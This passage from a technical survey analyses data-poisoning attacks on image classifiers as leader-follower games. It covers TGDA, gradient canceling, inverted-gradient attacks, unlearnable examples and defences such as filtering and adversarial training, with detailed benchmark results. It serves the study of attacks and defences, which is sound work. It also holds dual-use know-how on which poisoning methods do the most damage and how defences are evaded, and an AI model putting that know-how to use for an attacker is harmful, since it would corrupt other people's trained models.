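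Large networks have many such directions, so they usually have many best responses. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its output on every training example is a + b. With the same ten examples as before, any pair with a + b = x/10 is a best response. The Hessian then has no inverse, and the condition that the training gradient stays at zero no longer determines how a and b change with the poison.

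Suppose also that the output on the clean validation inputs is a, so that ℓ = a²/2. If x = 1, a learner that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.05, 0.05), because gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount. A learner that starts at (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.35, −0.25). Both fit the training data equally well, but the second has a clean loss 49 times as high. An attacker that simulates only one of these learners could badly misjudge the damage to the other.

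Vicol and colleagues suggest using the smallest response that satisfies the equations. In this example, a and b each rise by 1/20 for every unit increase in x, which matches the result of gradient descent from either starting point. For real networks, this match is not guaranteed. Lu and colleagues mention a 2021 finding that influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian to estimate a training example's effect, are inaccurate for neural networks.

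Lu and colleagues trained new models on the finished poison, so these problems don't invalidate the damage they measured. But the problems do mean that the poison may not be the worst possible for its budget, so the measured damage is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

### Warm and cold starts

The attacker also has to decide where its simulated learner should start after each change to the poison. With a cold start, the learner restarts from its initial parameters and trains to convergence. This is close to what a real learner does, but it requires a full training run for every attacker step. With a warm start, which TGDA uses, the learner continues from its current parameters, usually for only a few steps.

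If the model has a unique best response, warm-started and cold-started training reach the same parameters, provided both converge. If there are many best responses, a warm-started model can retain the effects of data that are no longer in its training set. Suppose one dataset requires a = 1 and leaves b free, and the next requires b = 1 and leaves a free. A model that starts at (0, 0) and trains on the first dataset moves to (1, 0). Continuing on the second dataset moves it to (1, 1), which fits both. A cold-started model trains only on the second dataset, again from (0, 0), and ends at (0, 1).

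Vicol and colleagues show how strong this memory can be, using a task called dataset distillation. The aim is to design a few artificial images so that a model trained only on them does well on a large set of real images. This is also a bilevel program, with the aim of poisoning reversed. With 10,000 real MNIST images and a linear classifier, the accuracy on the real images was:

| Method | One artificial image | Ten artificial images |
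|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| New model trained on the final warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

The warm-started model learned all ten digits because the single training image and its label kept changing, and the model accumulated what it learned from each version. The final image was nearly useless for training a new model. Vicol and colleagues point out that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention describes the solutions such methods find, since the follower's choice among its best responses depends on its history.

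A poisoning attack could fail in the same way. The simulated learner might get steadily worse as it trained on hundreds of successive versions of the poison, while the final version did little harm to a new model. An attacker that looked only at the simulated learner would greatly overestimate the attack's success.

The effect may be weaker in poisoning. In the distillation task, each artificial image makes up all or a tenth of the training data. In poisoning at ε = 3%, the clean examples make up about 97% of the learner's data and don't change between rounds, so they should keep pulling the simulated learner back towards a model that a new training run might also reach.

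Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on MNIST. These are the accuracies after the attack, in per cent:

| | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 92.35 | 98.04 | 99.13 |
| Warm start | 89.56 | 96.54 | 98.02 |
| Cold start | 89.84 | 96.77 | 98.33 |

The warm-start attack did slightly more damage to all three models, by 0.23 to 0.31 points. The poison still worked on newly trained models, so the simulated learner's memory evidently didn't ruin it.

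The comparison is less informative about cold starts. Lu and colleagues' version restarts from the trained clean model's parameters, while a real learner would start from random ones. The update as printed also returns to the clean parameters before every step, so the simulated learner never gets more than one step from the clean model. Lu and colleagues didn't test a full cold start, which would train a new network after each change to the poison.

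## How much damage the attacker-led game does to neural networks

Before 2022, most tests of indiscriminate poisoning used small problems. Many used only the ones and sevens from MNIST, pictures of dogs and fish, or a training set of 1,000 images, and most attacked support vector machines or logistic regression. Lu and colleagues ran TGDA on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with earlier attacks at the same poison budget.

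The procedure was the same for both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker added 1,050 poisoned images to 35,000 clean ones, again a budget of ε = 3%, and the learner then trained a model from scratch. The damage is the drop in accuracy on 10,000 clean test images.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

These are the drops in accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points:

| Attack | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
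|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Back-gradient is the unrolling attack that took up to 29 times as long to run as TGDA. Like the original zero-sum attack, it did almost as much damage to logistic regression as TGDA did, but very little to the neural networks.

Label flipping might have done slightly better with a different rule. Lu and colleagues replaced each label y with 10 − y, so every 5 kept its correct label and every 0 was labelled 10, which is not a digit.

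On CIFAR-10, they compared TGDA with MetaPoison, a 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues that unrolls two training steps for each of 24 simulated learners and averages the results.

| | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison (%) | 69.44 | 94.95 |
| Drop, label flipping (points) | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Drop, MetaPoison | 1.30 | 2.05 |
| Drop, TGDA | 4.29 | 5.54 |

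TGDA did much more damage than MetaPoison, but Huang and colleagues had designed MetaPoison for targeted attacks. MetaPoison was faster, taking 108 hours on ResNet-18 compared with 162 for TGDA on eight GPUs. The paper gives MetaPoison's accuracy drop on the small network as 1.13, but its accuracy figures give 1.30.

The damage looks larger when counted in errors. The convolutional network misclassified 87 of the 10,000 MNIST test images before the attack and 198 after it. ResNet-18's errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 505 to 1,059. Both error rates more than doubled, while that of logistic regression on MNIST rose by only about a third.

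On MNIST, the ranking of models by robustness depends on how we measure damage. If we count percentage points of accuracy lost, the results support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that neural networks are more robust than logistic regression and that convolutional networks are the most robust, but the order reverses if we count the relative increase in errors. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate model suffered more by either measure.

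### Larger training sets and larger budgets

Lu and colleagues also ran back-gradient and an older attack on support vector machines against training sets of different sizes, using only ones and sevens. The attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even though ε stayed at 3% and the number of poisoned images therefore grew in proportion. One possible reason is that a model trained on few examples overfits, which gives each example more influence. Small training sets also make slow attacks look practical, because at ε = 3% an attacker needs only 30 poisoned images for a training set of 1,000.

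Damage grows much more slowly than the attacker's budget. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested TGDA at ε = 3%, 10% and 100%. The convolutional network on MNIST lost 1.11, 1.31 and 4.76 points of accuracy, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost 5.54, 6.28 and 17.21. Across all the models they tested, 33 times as much poison did only three to four times as much damage. On the MNIST convolutional network, each extra test error took 11 poisoned images at ε = 3% and 88 at ε = 100%.

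Lu and colleagues had hoped for an attack whose damage, in percentage points, far exceeded ε, as theory suggests is possible in simpler settings. At a budget of 3%, TGDA's damage slightly exceeded ε on the harder image datasets. On MNIST, its best results against logistic regression were just above 3 points, and its damage to both neural networks was well below that.

### Poison prepared for a different model

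An attacker may not know which model the learner will train. Lu and colleagues tested this case by computing poison against one model, called the surrogate, and then training a different model on the poisoned data. The table gives the drop in accuracy on MNIST at ε = 3%.

| Surrogate | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
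| Small network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison computed on the two simpler models did much less damage to other models. Poison computed on the convolutional network was effective against all three, so an attacker that doesn't know the learner's model would do best to compute its poison on that network, if it has time for the longer computation.

The poison designed for the convolutional network hurt logistic regression more than the poison designed for logistic regression did. No poison with the same budget can do more damage than the attacker's best move, so TGDA missed the Stackelberg equilibrium even on a convex model. The attacker in these tests had the learner's exact training data, so the tests don't show how well the poison would work if the attacker had to guess the data as well as the model.

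### Four defences

Lu and colleagues tested three filters, each of which removed 3% of the training examples before the learner trained its final model. The loss filter removes the examples with the highest loss, and the influence filter removes those with the largest estimated effect on the trained model. Sever, published in 2019, finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most and removes the outliers along it. The fourth defence, MaxUp, keeps all the data but makes several randomly altered copies of each example and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

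| Drop in accuracy (points) | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Loss filter | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Influence filter | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Sever | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| MaxUp | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Sever's effect in the table is fairly small, although Lu and colleagues write that it "significantly" reduces the attack's effectiveness. On the small network, it reduced the accuracy drop from 1.50 to 1.32 points, or 18 test images in 10,000. Sever removed about 12% of the damage to each network and 24% of the damage to logistic regression. A perfect filter that removed 3% of the data could have caught all the poison.

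The other defences had almost no effect on the networks. The figures may slightly understate how well the filters worked, because removing clean examples can also lower accuracy, and the table doesn't separate that loss from the damage done by the remaining poison.

TGDA's poison is hard to filter partly because the images made for the two networks closely resemble real digits and have the correct labels. The images made for logistic regression are visibly different, which may be why the filters worked better there.

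### Gradient canceling

In 2023, Lu and colleagues published a much stronger attack, gradient canceling, which is a version of the target-model approach described earlier. The attacker alters a trained model's parameters to make a target, then creates poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that target. The table compares the accuracy drops from the two attacks, again after training from scratch. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training images.

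| Dataset and model | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient canceling, ε = 3% | TGDA, ε = 100% | Gradient canceling, ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 22.97 | 8.97 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, small network | 1.50 | 6.10 | 5.49 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.11 | 9.55 | 4.76 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 17.21 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 14.33 | 20.15 |

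At ε = 3%, gradient canceling did two to nine times as much damage as TGDA. On the MNIST convolutional network, it lowered accuracy by 2.77 points at ε = 0.8%, more than twice the drop TGDA caused at ε = 10%.

The largest gap at 3% is on logistic regression, which is convex and doesn't have the problems with multiple best responses that affect neural networks. Those problems therefore can't be the only reason TGDA is weak. TGDA also seems to have moved the learner's parameters far enough, but mostly in harmless directions. Its poison changed the small network's parameters by 55% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. When Lu and colleagues changed the same parameters directly by 50%, in a direction chosen to do harm, accuracy fell by 20.03 points.

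Gradient canceling's advantage seems to come mainly from its targets. Lu and colleagues also ran it using as targets the models that TGDA's poison had produced at ε = 100%. With a budget of 3%, it then lowered the three MNIST models' accuracy by 2.66, 1.39 and 0.98 points, slightly less than TGDA itself did.

Some of the extra damage also depends on pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the MNIST poison to that range, the accuracy drop at ε = 3% fell from 6.10 to 3.25 points on the small network and from 9.55 to 5.87 on the convolutional one. Adding the Sever defence reduced the drops to about 2.3 and 4.4 points, still more than TGDA caused without any defence.

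### Learners that start from a pre-trained network

Many learners now take a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset, keep its parameters fixed, and train only a new final layer for their own task. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested how well poison works on such a learner. The learner classified CIFAR-10 images using either a ResNet-18 pre-trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images or a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

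They ran each attack twice, once with no limits on the poisoned images and once with two constraints. The constraints kept pixel values within the normal range and penalised any difference between a poisoned image and the real image it started from. The table gives the drop in accuracy at ε = 3%.

| Attack | Pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| TGDA, unconstrained | 4.28 | 5.19 |
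| TGDA, constrained | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Gradient canceling, unconstrained | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient canceling, constrained | 2.50 | 4.40 |

The constraints removed almost all of gradient canceling's advantage over TGDA. Without them, gradient canceling produced poisoned images that looked like noise, with pixel values 100 to 290 times larger than normal. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so an attacker who can only put pictures on the web can't deliver this poison.

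Lu and colleagues then developed a stronger constrained attack called feature matching. A pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer takes only these as input. The attacker first works out which features would push the final layer towards a bad target, then looks for images that resemble real ones but have roughly those features. The attack lowered the first model's accuracy by 6.30 points and the second's by 21.53, but most of the second drop came from 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images, which had abnormally large pixel values. After a simple filter removed those images, the second model's drop was 7.21 points.

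The results were similar for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. Its accuracy without poison was 98.90%. Unconstrained gradient canceling lowered this by 40.12 points, and the constrained version lowered it by 4.28. Feature matching lowered it by 6.33 points after the filter had removed the abnormal images.

### An attacker that adapts during training

The attackers described so far finish their poison before the learner trains. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker that sees the learner's current parameters at every training step and adds new poison to the next batch of data. The attacker computes the gradient that would do the most harm at that step, then searches for images that produce a similar one.

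This attack made three out of four training runs on CIFAR-10 diverge when poison made up 1% of each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues describe it as the first poisoning attack to make a neural network useless with a minority of poisoned data. The poisoned images in these runs had ordinary pixel values but didn't have to resemble real pictures.

The attack's effect depends heavily on how the learner trains. Those runs used plain gradient descent on small batches. When the learner used Adam, a common variant that rescales the gradient before each step, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3% at the same level of poison. At 20% poison it was still 62.1%, although the learner needed 22 passes through the data instead of four to reach its best result. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that vision transformers were harder to attack and that stopping training early limited the damage.

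This is a different game from the one TGDA solves, because the attacker responds repeatedly to what the learner has just done instead of committing to its data in advance. It therefore needs access to the training run in progress, which someone who posts pictures or comments online doesn't have.

Researchers have since tried using inverted gradients when the attacker has less control over training. In the MNIST experiments in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker doesn't choose the order of the learner's training examples. After five passes through the data, some poisoned models were still much less accurate, while others had recovered almost fully. Five passes is a short run, since Lu and colleagues trained for 100 in their tests.

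### The practical threat

The results suggest that an attacker that must commit to its data in advance poses a modest threat to neural networks. Attacks with a budget of 3% and poison that could pass for ordinary images lowered accuracy by about 1 to 7 points. That can double the error rate of a good classifier, but it doesn't make the model useless. The much larger drops came from images that a simple check of pixel values would reject.

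Even 3% is a lot of data to control. In LAION-400M it would be about 12 million images, or 300 times the share that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could control for $60. In most of these tests, the attacker also had the learner's whole clean training set and knew the learner's model. It needed days of computing to poison a dataset of 35,000 images.

The evidence comes mostly from small image datasets, and some recent studies still use them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests label flipping on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, with three types of non-neural classifier. We can't safely extrapolate from these results to large models trained on web data. Larger training sets appeared harder to poison in the 2022 tests, but Lu and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison with TGDA or with stronger attacks.

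Attackers with narrower aims can have a much larger effect with less poisoned data. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), poisoning 1% of one dataset made a backdoor succeed at least 97% of the time in a simple one-neuron model, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker relabelled 48 trucks as cars, or 0.5% of a vehicle classifier's training set. The trained model mistook trucks for cars 95.7% of the time, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could have lowered overall accuracy by at most 3 points.

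## The game in which every training example is perturbed

A company may want people to look at its published photographs but not train models on them. It can change every image slightly before publication, so that a model trained on the published copies does badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers call these altered images unlearnable examples. In this game, the data owner is the attacker and the learner is anyone who trains on the images. Lu and colleagues model it by removing the clean training set from their own poisoning game, so the learner minimises only L(D_p, w).

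Liu and colleagues based an attack on this game in 2024. Their attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most r = 8/255. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the limit is eight steps, a change that is hard to see. The labels stay correct, and the learner never sees the original images.

Write x for all the perturbations together, f(x, w) for the training loss on the perturbed images and ℓ(w) for the loss on clean ones. With Liu and colleagues' margin η, the learner may end up with any model in the set

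B_η(x) = {w : f(x, w) < min_{w′} f(x, w′) + η}

Under the pessimistic convention, the attacker's cost is

V(x) = sup_{w ∈ B_η(x)} −ℓ(w)

and the attacker looks for the x that makes V as small as possible.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Liu and colleagues prove that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium if both loss functions are continuous and the learner's parameters lie in a compact set, for example with every parameter between −E and E for some fixed E. The allowed perturbations also form a compact set, since none can exceed 8/255.

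A continuous function on a compact set always has a minimum, but V may jump, because the set of near-best models can change abruptly as x changes. The proof needs only a weaker property called lower semicontinuity, which means that V can jump down at a point but never up.

V has this property because any model the learner can choose at x is still available at nearby perturbations. Suppose η = 0.1 and a model's training loss is 0.08 above the minimum at x. A very small change to x changes both the model's training loss and the minimum very slightly, so the gap stays below 0.1 and the learner can still choose that model. The attacker's objective has the same value for the model as before, so V can't be much lower just beside x than at x.

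There is a sequence of allowed perturbations along which the attacker's cost V approaches its infimum. Because the set of allowed perturbations is compact, a subsequence converges to an allowed perturbation x*. Since V is lower semicontinuous, V(x*) equals the infimum, so x* is a best move for the attacker.

The argument fails without the margin η, because V can then jump up, as the leader's cost did in Salas's example of a pessimistic leader with no best move.

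All equilibria have the same cost V, but there may be many of them, and the proof gives no method for finding one. It also doesn't establish how much damage an equilibrium does, since the theorem would hold even if r were so small that no perturbation did any harm. A data owner would probably prefer an upper bound on the accuracy any learner can reach. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes separate work that uses a smoothing technique to certify such bounds.

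### A solver that uses only ordinary gradients

Total gradient descent-ascent needs products with the Hessian of the training loss. Liu and colleagues avoid these with a solver that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022) presented in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*. It starts from the value function f*(x) = min_w f(x, w), the lowest training loss the learner can reach on the poison x. A model w is a best response exactly when the gap

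q(x, w) = f(x, w) − f*(x)

is zero. The two-level problem becomes a single problem in x and w together, which is to raise ℓ(w) while keeping the gap closed.

The gradient of q includes the gradient of f*, which can be computed without the learner's response rate. When w minimizes f, a small change in w has no first-order effect on f, so the gradient of f* is the gradient of f with respect to x, with w held at its minimizing value.

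Finding that best value exactly would take a full training run. The solver instead takes T ordinary training steps from the current w, and treats the result as if it were the minimum. Liu and colleagues use T = 10. In each round, both players then move together:

(x, w) ← (x, w) + β(∇ℓ − λ∇q)

λ = max(0, c + (∇ℓ · ∇q)/‖∇q‖²)

Here β is the step size and c is a positive constant, which is 1.5 in Liu and colleagues' attack. The multiplier λ is just large enough to make the gap shrink at a set rate, and is zero if ∇q is zero.

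Suppose every honest example is 0, the attacker adds the same number x to each, and the learner fits w by minimizing half the squared error. Then f = (w − x)²/2, f* = 0 and ℓ = w²/2. The attack starts at x = w = 0.5, with β = 0.1. The gap f − f* is zero there, so the first step only raises ℓ, moving w to 0.55 and leaving x unchanged. The gradient of the gap is now −0.05 for x and 0.05 for w, which gives λ = 7. The next step moves x to 0.535 and w to 0.57. The simulated learner moves towards a worse model, and the poison moves in the same direction so that the worse model fits the data.

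As in Lu and colleagues' attack, a neural network generates the poison, and the solver adjusts the network's parameters. The network's last layer keeps every perturbation within the limit.

Ye and colleagues prove that their solver approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order gain, if the losses are smooth and bounded and some further conditions hold. This point may be far from the attacker's best move.

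The theorem uses the pessimistic convention, but the solver uses the optimistic one. The solver chooses x and w together to make ℓ large, so among models that fit the poison equally well, it favours the one that does worst on clean images. Liu and colleagues present the optimistic problem as a simplification of the pessimistic one, but even an exact solution to it may not be the equilibrium whose existence they proved.

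### An objective with an upper limit

The cross-entropy loss on clean images is the obvious objective for the attacker, but it has no upper limit. Once a model misclassifies an image, the attacker can keep raising the loss without causing another mistake. For example, lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the loss from 4.6 to 9.2. The existence theorem covers cross-entropy because it restricts the parameters to a compact set, but the published algorithm does not.

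When Liu and colleagues tried cross-entropy as the objective, the attacker's gradients grew to about a hundred times the size of those from a different objective they used later, and kept growing. Even when they capped the gradients, the simulated learner's training loss failed to converge.

They replaced cross-entropy with the logarithm of the smallest probability that the model gives to any wrong label:

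log min_{k ≠ y} p_k

With ten classes, this quantity can't exceed log(1/9), or about −2.2, which it reaches when the correct label has probability 0 and each of the nine wrong labels has probability 1/9. Raising this quantity also forces the cross-entropy up. For example, if every wrong label has a probability of at least 0.11, the correct one has at most 0.01, so the cross-entropy is at least 4.6.

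A high score on the new objective implies a high cross-entropy, but the reverse is not true, although Liu and colleagues call the two objectives equivalent for solving the game. A model that is certain of a single wrong label has a very high cross-entropy but a very low score on the new objective. The new objective therefore favors models that spread their probability over all the wrong labels, although a confidently wrong model is just as inaccurate.

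### Is the equilibrium the strongest attack?

Training on the perturbed images instead of the originals reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.36% to 13.25%, where guessing would give 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.59% to 8.35%. The same poison reduced the accuracy of four other types of network to between 12.97% and 14.68%. Accuracy also stayed low throughout training, whereas under several other attacks it rose early on before falling. A learner with a few clean images could exploit such a peak by stopping early.

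The generator also works on images it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained it on 60% of CIFAR-10 and then used it to perturb the whole training set, which still cut accuracy to about 20%. An owner who keeps acquiring photographs could protect each new one without solving the game again.

A simpler method, error-minimising noise, did better in the same comparison. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced this loss-lowering method, which Lu and colleagues also tested. The learner's model learns to recognise the label from the noise, so learning from the picture itself would do little to lower the loss further. The model then performs poorly on clean images, which carry no noise. Its accuracy was 10.16% on CIFAR-10 and 1.90% on CIFAR-100.

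Liu and colleagues nevertheless state that the equilibrium gives the most powerful attack. This is true almost by definition if the attacker's payoff is the learner's error rate on new data, because an equilibrium is then a perturbation that minimises the highest accuracy among the near-best models. They prove that this version of the game has an equilibrium too. But their solver maximises a different objective, measures it on the training images, breaks ties in the attacker's favour rather than the learner's, and may stop at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium.

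The 10.16% suggests that the solver had not found the equilibrium. If it had, a rival attack with the same limit could do better only because of which near-best model the training run happened to produce. The figure doesn't contradict the theorem, because each figure comes from a trained model that may not be the most accurate of the near-best ones.

An even cruder attack can do more damage. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) considered the two-level problem intractable for neural networks, so they froze the follower. They trained one model on clean data, perturbed each image so that this model misclassified it, and published the image with its correct label. Freezing the follower achieved almost nothing when Lu and colleagues injected 3% poison, but with every image perturbed it left a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 6.25%, worse than guessing.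 The perturbed images seem to contain features of the wrong class, which a new model learns to associate with the correct label. Fowl and colleagues supported this explanation by showing that the same images were almost as useful as clean ones when labelled with the wrong class.

The ranking of these attacks changes from one laboratory to another. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) and *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both retested all three. The table gives the learner's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

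| Test by | Game attack | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | not tested | 19.85 | 6.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | 13.25 | 10.16 | 20.28 |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 12.76 | 23.79 | 9.51 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 11.71 | 18.26 | 31.41 |

The game attack beat error-minimising noise in both retests, and its results varied by less than 2 points across the three tests, compared with 14 and 25 points for the other two attacks. It looks like the most dependable of the three, but it was not the strongest in two of the tests. Differences of a few points near 10% matter little to a data owner, and far less than how the learner responds.

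### When the learner uses adversarial training

In adversarial training, the learner changes its own loss function. For every training image, it searches within a radius s for the change that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image. Researchers developed this method to protect trained models from manipulated inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that it is also a principled response to perturbed training data.

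Their argument is short. Suppose s is at least as large as the attacker's limit r. The original image then lies within the learner's search radius, because one of the changes open to the learner is to subtract the attacker's perturbation. The highest loss within the radius must be at least the loss on the original image. For any model,

clean loss ≤ adversarial loss on the perturbed data

so a learner that makes the right-hand side small has also made the left-hand side small. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the learner can make the right-hand side small, and if s is much larger than r, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

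Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 that had an accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images of 94.66% with ordinary training, 92.37% with adversarial training at s = 2/255 and 89.51% at s = 4/255.

An attacker that expects adversarial training can replace f with the adversarial loss and solve the new game. This loss is also continuous, so Liu and colleagues' existence theorem still applies. They solved a version with TRADES, a related loss that penalises a model for changing its predictions when an image changes slightly. Fu and colleagues had already extended error-minimising noise in the same way. Their robust error-minimising noise (REM) keeps the training loss low even after the learner alters the images to raise it as much as possible. Liu and colleagues compared these attacks on CIFAR-10. The table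 gives the learner's accuracy in per cent, and both attacks designed for adversarial training assume s = 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training | s = 2/255 | s = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36 | 92.41 | 89.82 |
| Ordinary game attack | 13.25 | 22.55 | 76.96 |
| Anticipating game attack | 17.86 | 21.19 | 52.79 |
| REM | 26.15 | 30.90 | 44.91 |

A learner with radius s = 4/255 recovered most of the accuracy lost to the ordinary attack, even though this was only half the attacker's radius and Tao and colleagues' inequality didn't apply. An attacker that anticipated this response lowered accuracy by another 24 points, and its attack was only slightly weaker against a learner that trained normally.

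The game attack was stronger than REM at the two smaller radii but weaker at s = 4/255. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their solver converges poorly when the radius is large. The attacker also has to guess the learner's radius well. When they solved the game for s = 2/255 and the learner used 4/255, accuracy rose from 52.79% to 60.11%.

Fu and colleagues use the same subtraction argument to show that anticipation has a limit. If the learner's search radius s is at least the attacker's radius r, the learner's search can always cancel the perturbation, so no perturbation can push the adversarial loss below the ordinary loss on the original image. Methods that work by lowering the training loss then don't help the attacker. Wang, Lu and colleagues' results fit this. With both radii at 8/255, adversarial training gave 83.80% accuracy against the ordinary game attack and 85.47% against REM,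 compared with 94.01% for ordinary training on clean images. It failed completely, with 9.60% accuracy, against an attack that changes a single pixel by more than 8/255, because the original image was then outside the learner's search radius.

The attacker has to anticipate the random crops and flips that learners routinely apply to images during training, as well as the loss function. Fu and colleagues' attack averages over such transformations. In their own test, the attack failed without that averaging, and a learner with s = 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy instead of 48.16%.

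Clean images from elsewhere weaken the attack as well. Fu and colleagues perturbed 80% of the training set with REM and trained with s = 2/255. The learner reached 82.98% accuracy, almost the same as the 83.37% it got from the clean fifth alone, and far above the 30.69% it got when every image was perturbed. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that some earlier perturbations raised accuracy when the learner mixed perturbed images with clean ones, but that its own perturbations lowered accuracy at every proportion tested.

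### Pre-trained models, compression and leaked pairs

Most of these attacks assume that the learner starts from random parameters. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested learners that start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then adjust all its parameters. A pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 23.17% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by the game attack, compared with 84.10% when trained on unperturbed images. A pre-trained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%, compared with 86.48%.

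Li and colleagues think that a pre-trained network recognises the content of the pictures, so it can connect that content to the labels without relying on the perturbations. When they replaced its layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on clean images fell steadily. In terms of the game, pre-training may affect which of several well-fitting models the learner reaches. The solver assumes the learner will reach one that suits the attacker, but a pre-trained learner is more likely to reach one that doesn't.

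The attacker needs to do more than simulate the right starting point. When Li and colleagues generated error-minimising noise using a pre-trained simulated learner, the real learner's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. Their own attack, BAIT, also changes the attacker's objective. The simulated learner trains on perturbed images with their correct labels, while the attacker adjusts each class's perturbation until adding it to an image of a different class makes the model predict the perturbation's class. BAIT reduced the two ResNets' accuracy to 14.40% and 14.82%.

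Simple image processing can remove much of the protection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks against seven defences. The table compares the game attack with their own attack, DUNE, for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| Learner's defence | Game attack (%) | DUNE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.71 | 13.26 |
| Adversarial training | 77.32 | 24.96 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 89.52 | 10.18 |
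| JPEG compression | 79.34 | 28.88 |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 85.60 | 57.49 |

Removing the colour from the images, which takes almost no effort, was enough to defeat the game attack. DUNE was much harder to defeat, but partly because its changes to the images are less restricted. Besides a perturbation of at most 8/255, it shifts the three colour channels of every image in a class by the same amounts, and only measures of visual similarity limit those shifts. Without the colour shifts, a learner using adversarial training reached 77.50% accuracy and one using JPEG compression reached 80.65%, about the same as against the game attack. A learner that expects colour shifts can also correct for them. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues normalised each image's colour channels before compressing it, accuracy on DUNE's images rose to 67.97%.

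The learner can do better still if it can run the attacker's software. Wang, Lu and colleagues consider a protection tool that anyone can use, as some existing tools for artists are. The learner runs the tool on a small set of clean images similar to the protected ones, then trains a diffusion model on the resulting pairs to turn perturbed images back into clean ones. With 500 pairs, this method restored accuracy against the game attack to 93.70%, compared with 94.01% on clean data. REM was harder to undo, with accuracy reaching 84.34% after 500 pairs and 93.50% after 4,000. The risk is particularly high for an owner who shares a trained generator so that others can protect new photographs, because the learner can use it to make a pair from every clean image it has.

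## Learners that expect poisoning: filters, randomisation and repeated play

An attacker that can only inject examples, rather than perturb every one, leaves the honest examples intact, so the learner can try to filter out the poisoned ones before training.

### What a filter can guarantee

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two simple filters. The sphere filter removes examples that are too far from the centroid (the average) of their class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the centroids of the two classes. In the version that favours the learner most, the learner knows the true centroids, so poison can't move the filter. The attacker then chooses from a fixed set of permitted points, and the algorithm finds an upper limit on the training loss that εN such points can cause. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of at most 0.07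 means an error rate of at most 7%.

They compared this fixed filter with one that uses the centroids of the poisoned data. The table gives the percentage error rates of support vector machines at a budget of ε = 30%.

| | MNIST ones and sevens | Dogs and fish |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed filter, worst attack found | 4 or less | 4 or less |
| Fixed filter, certified limit | 7 | 10 |
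| Filter fitted to the poisoned data, worst attack found | 40 | 22 |

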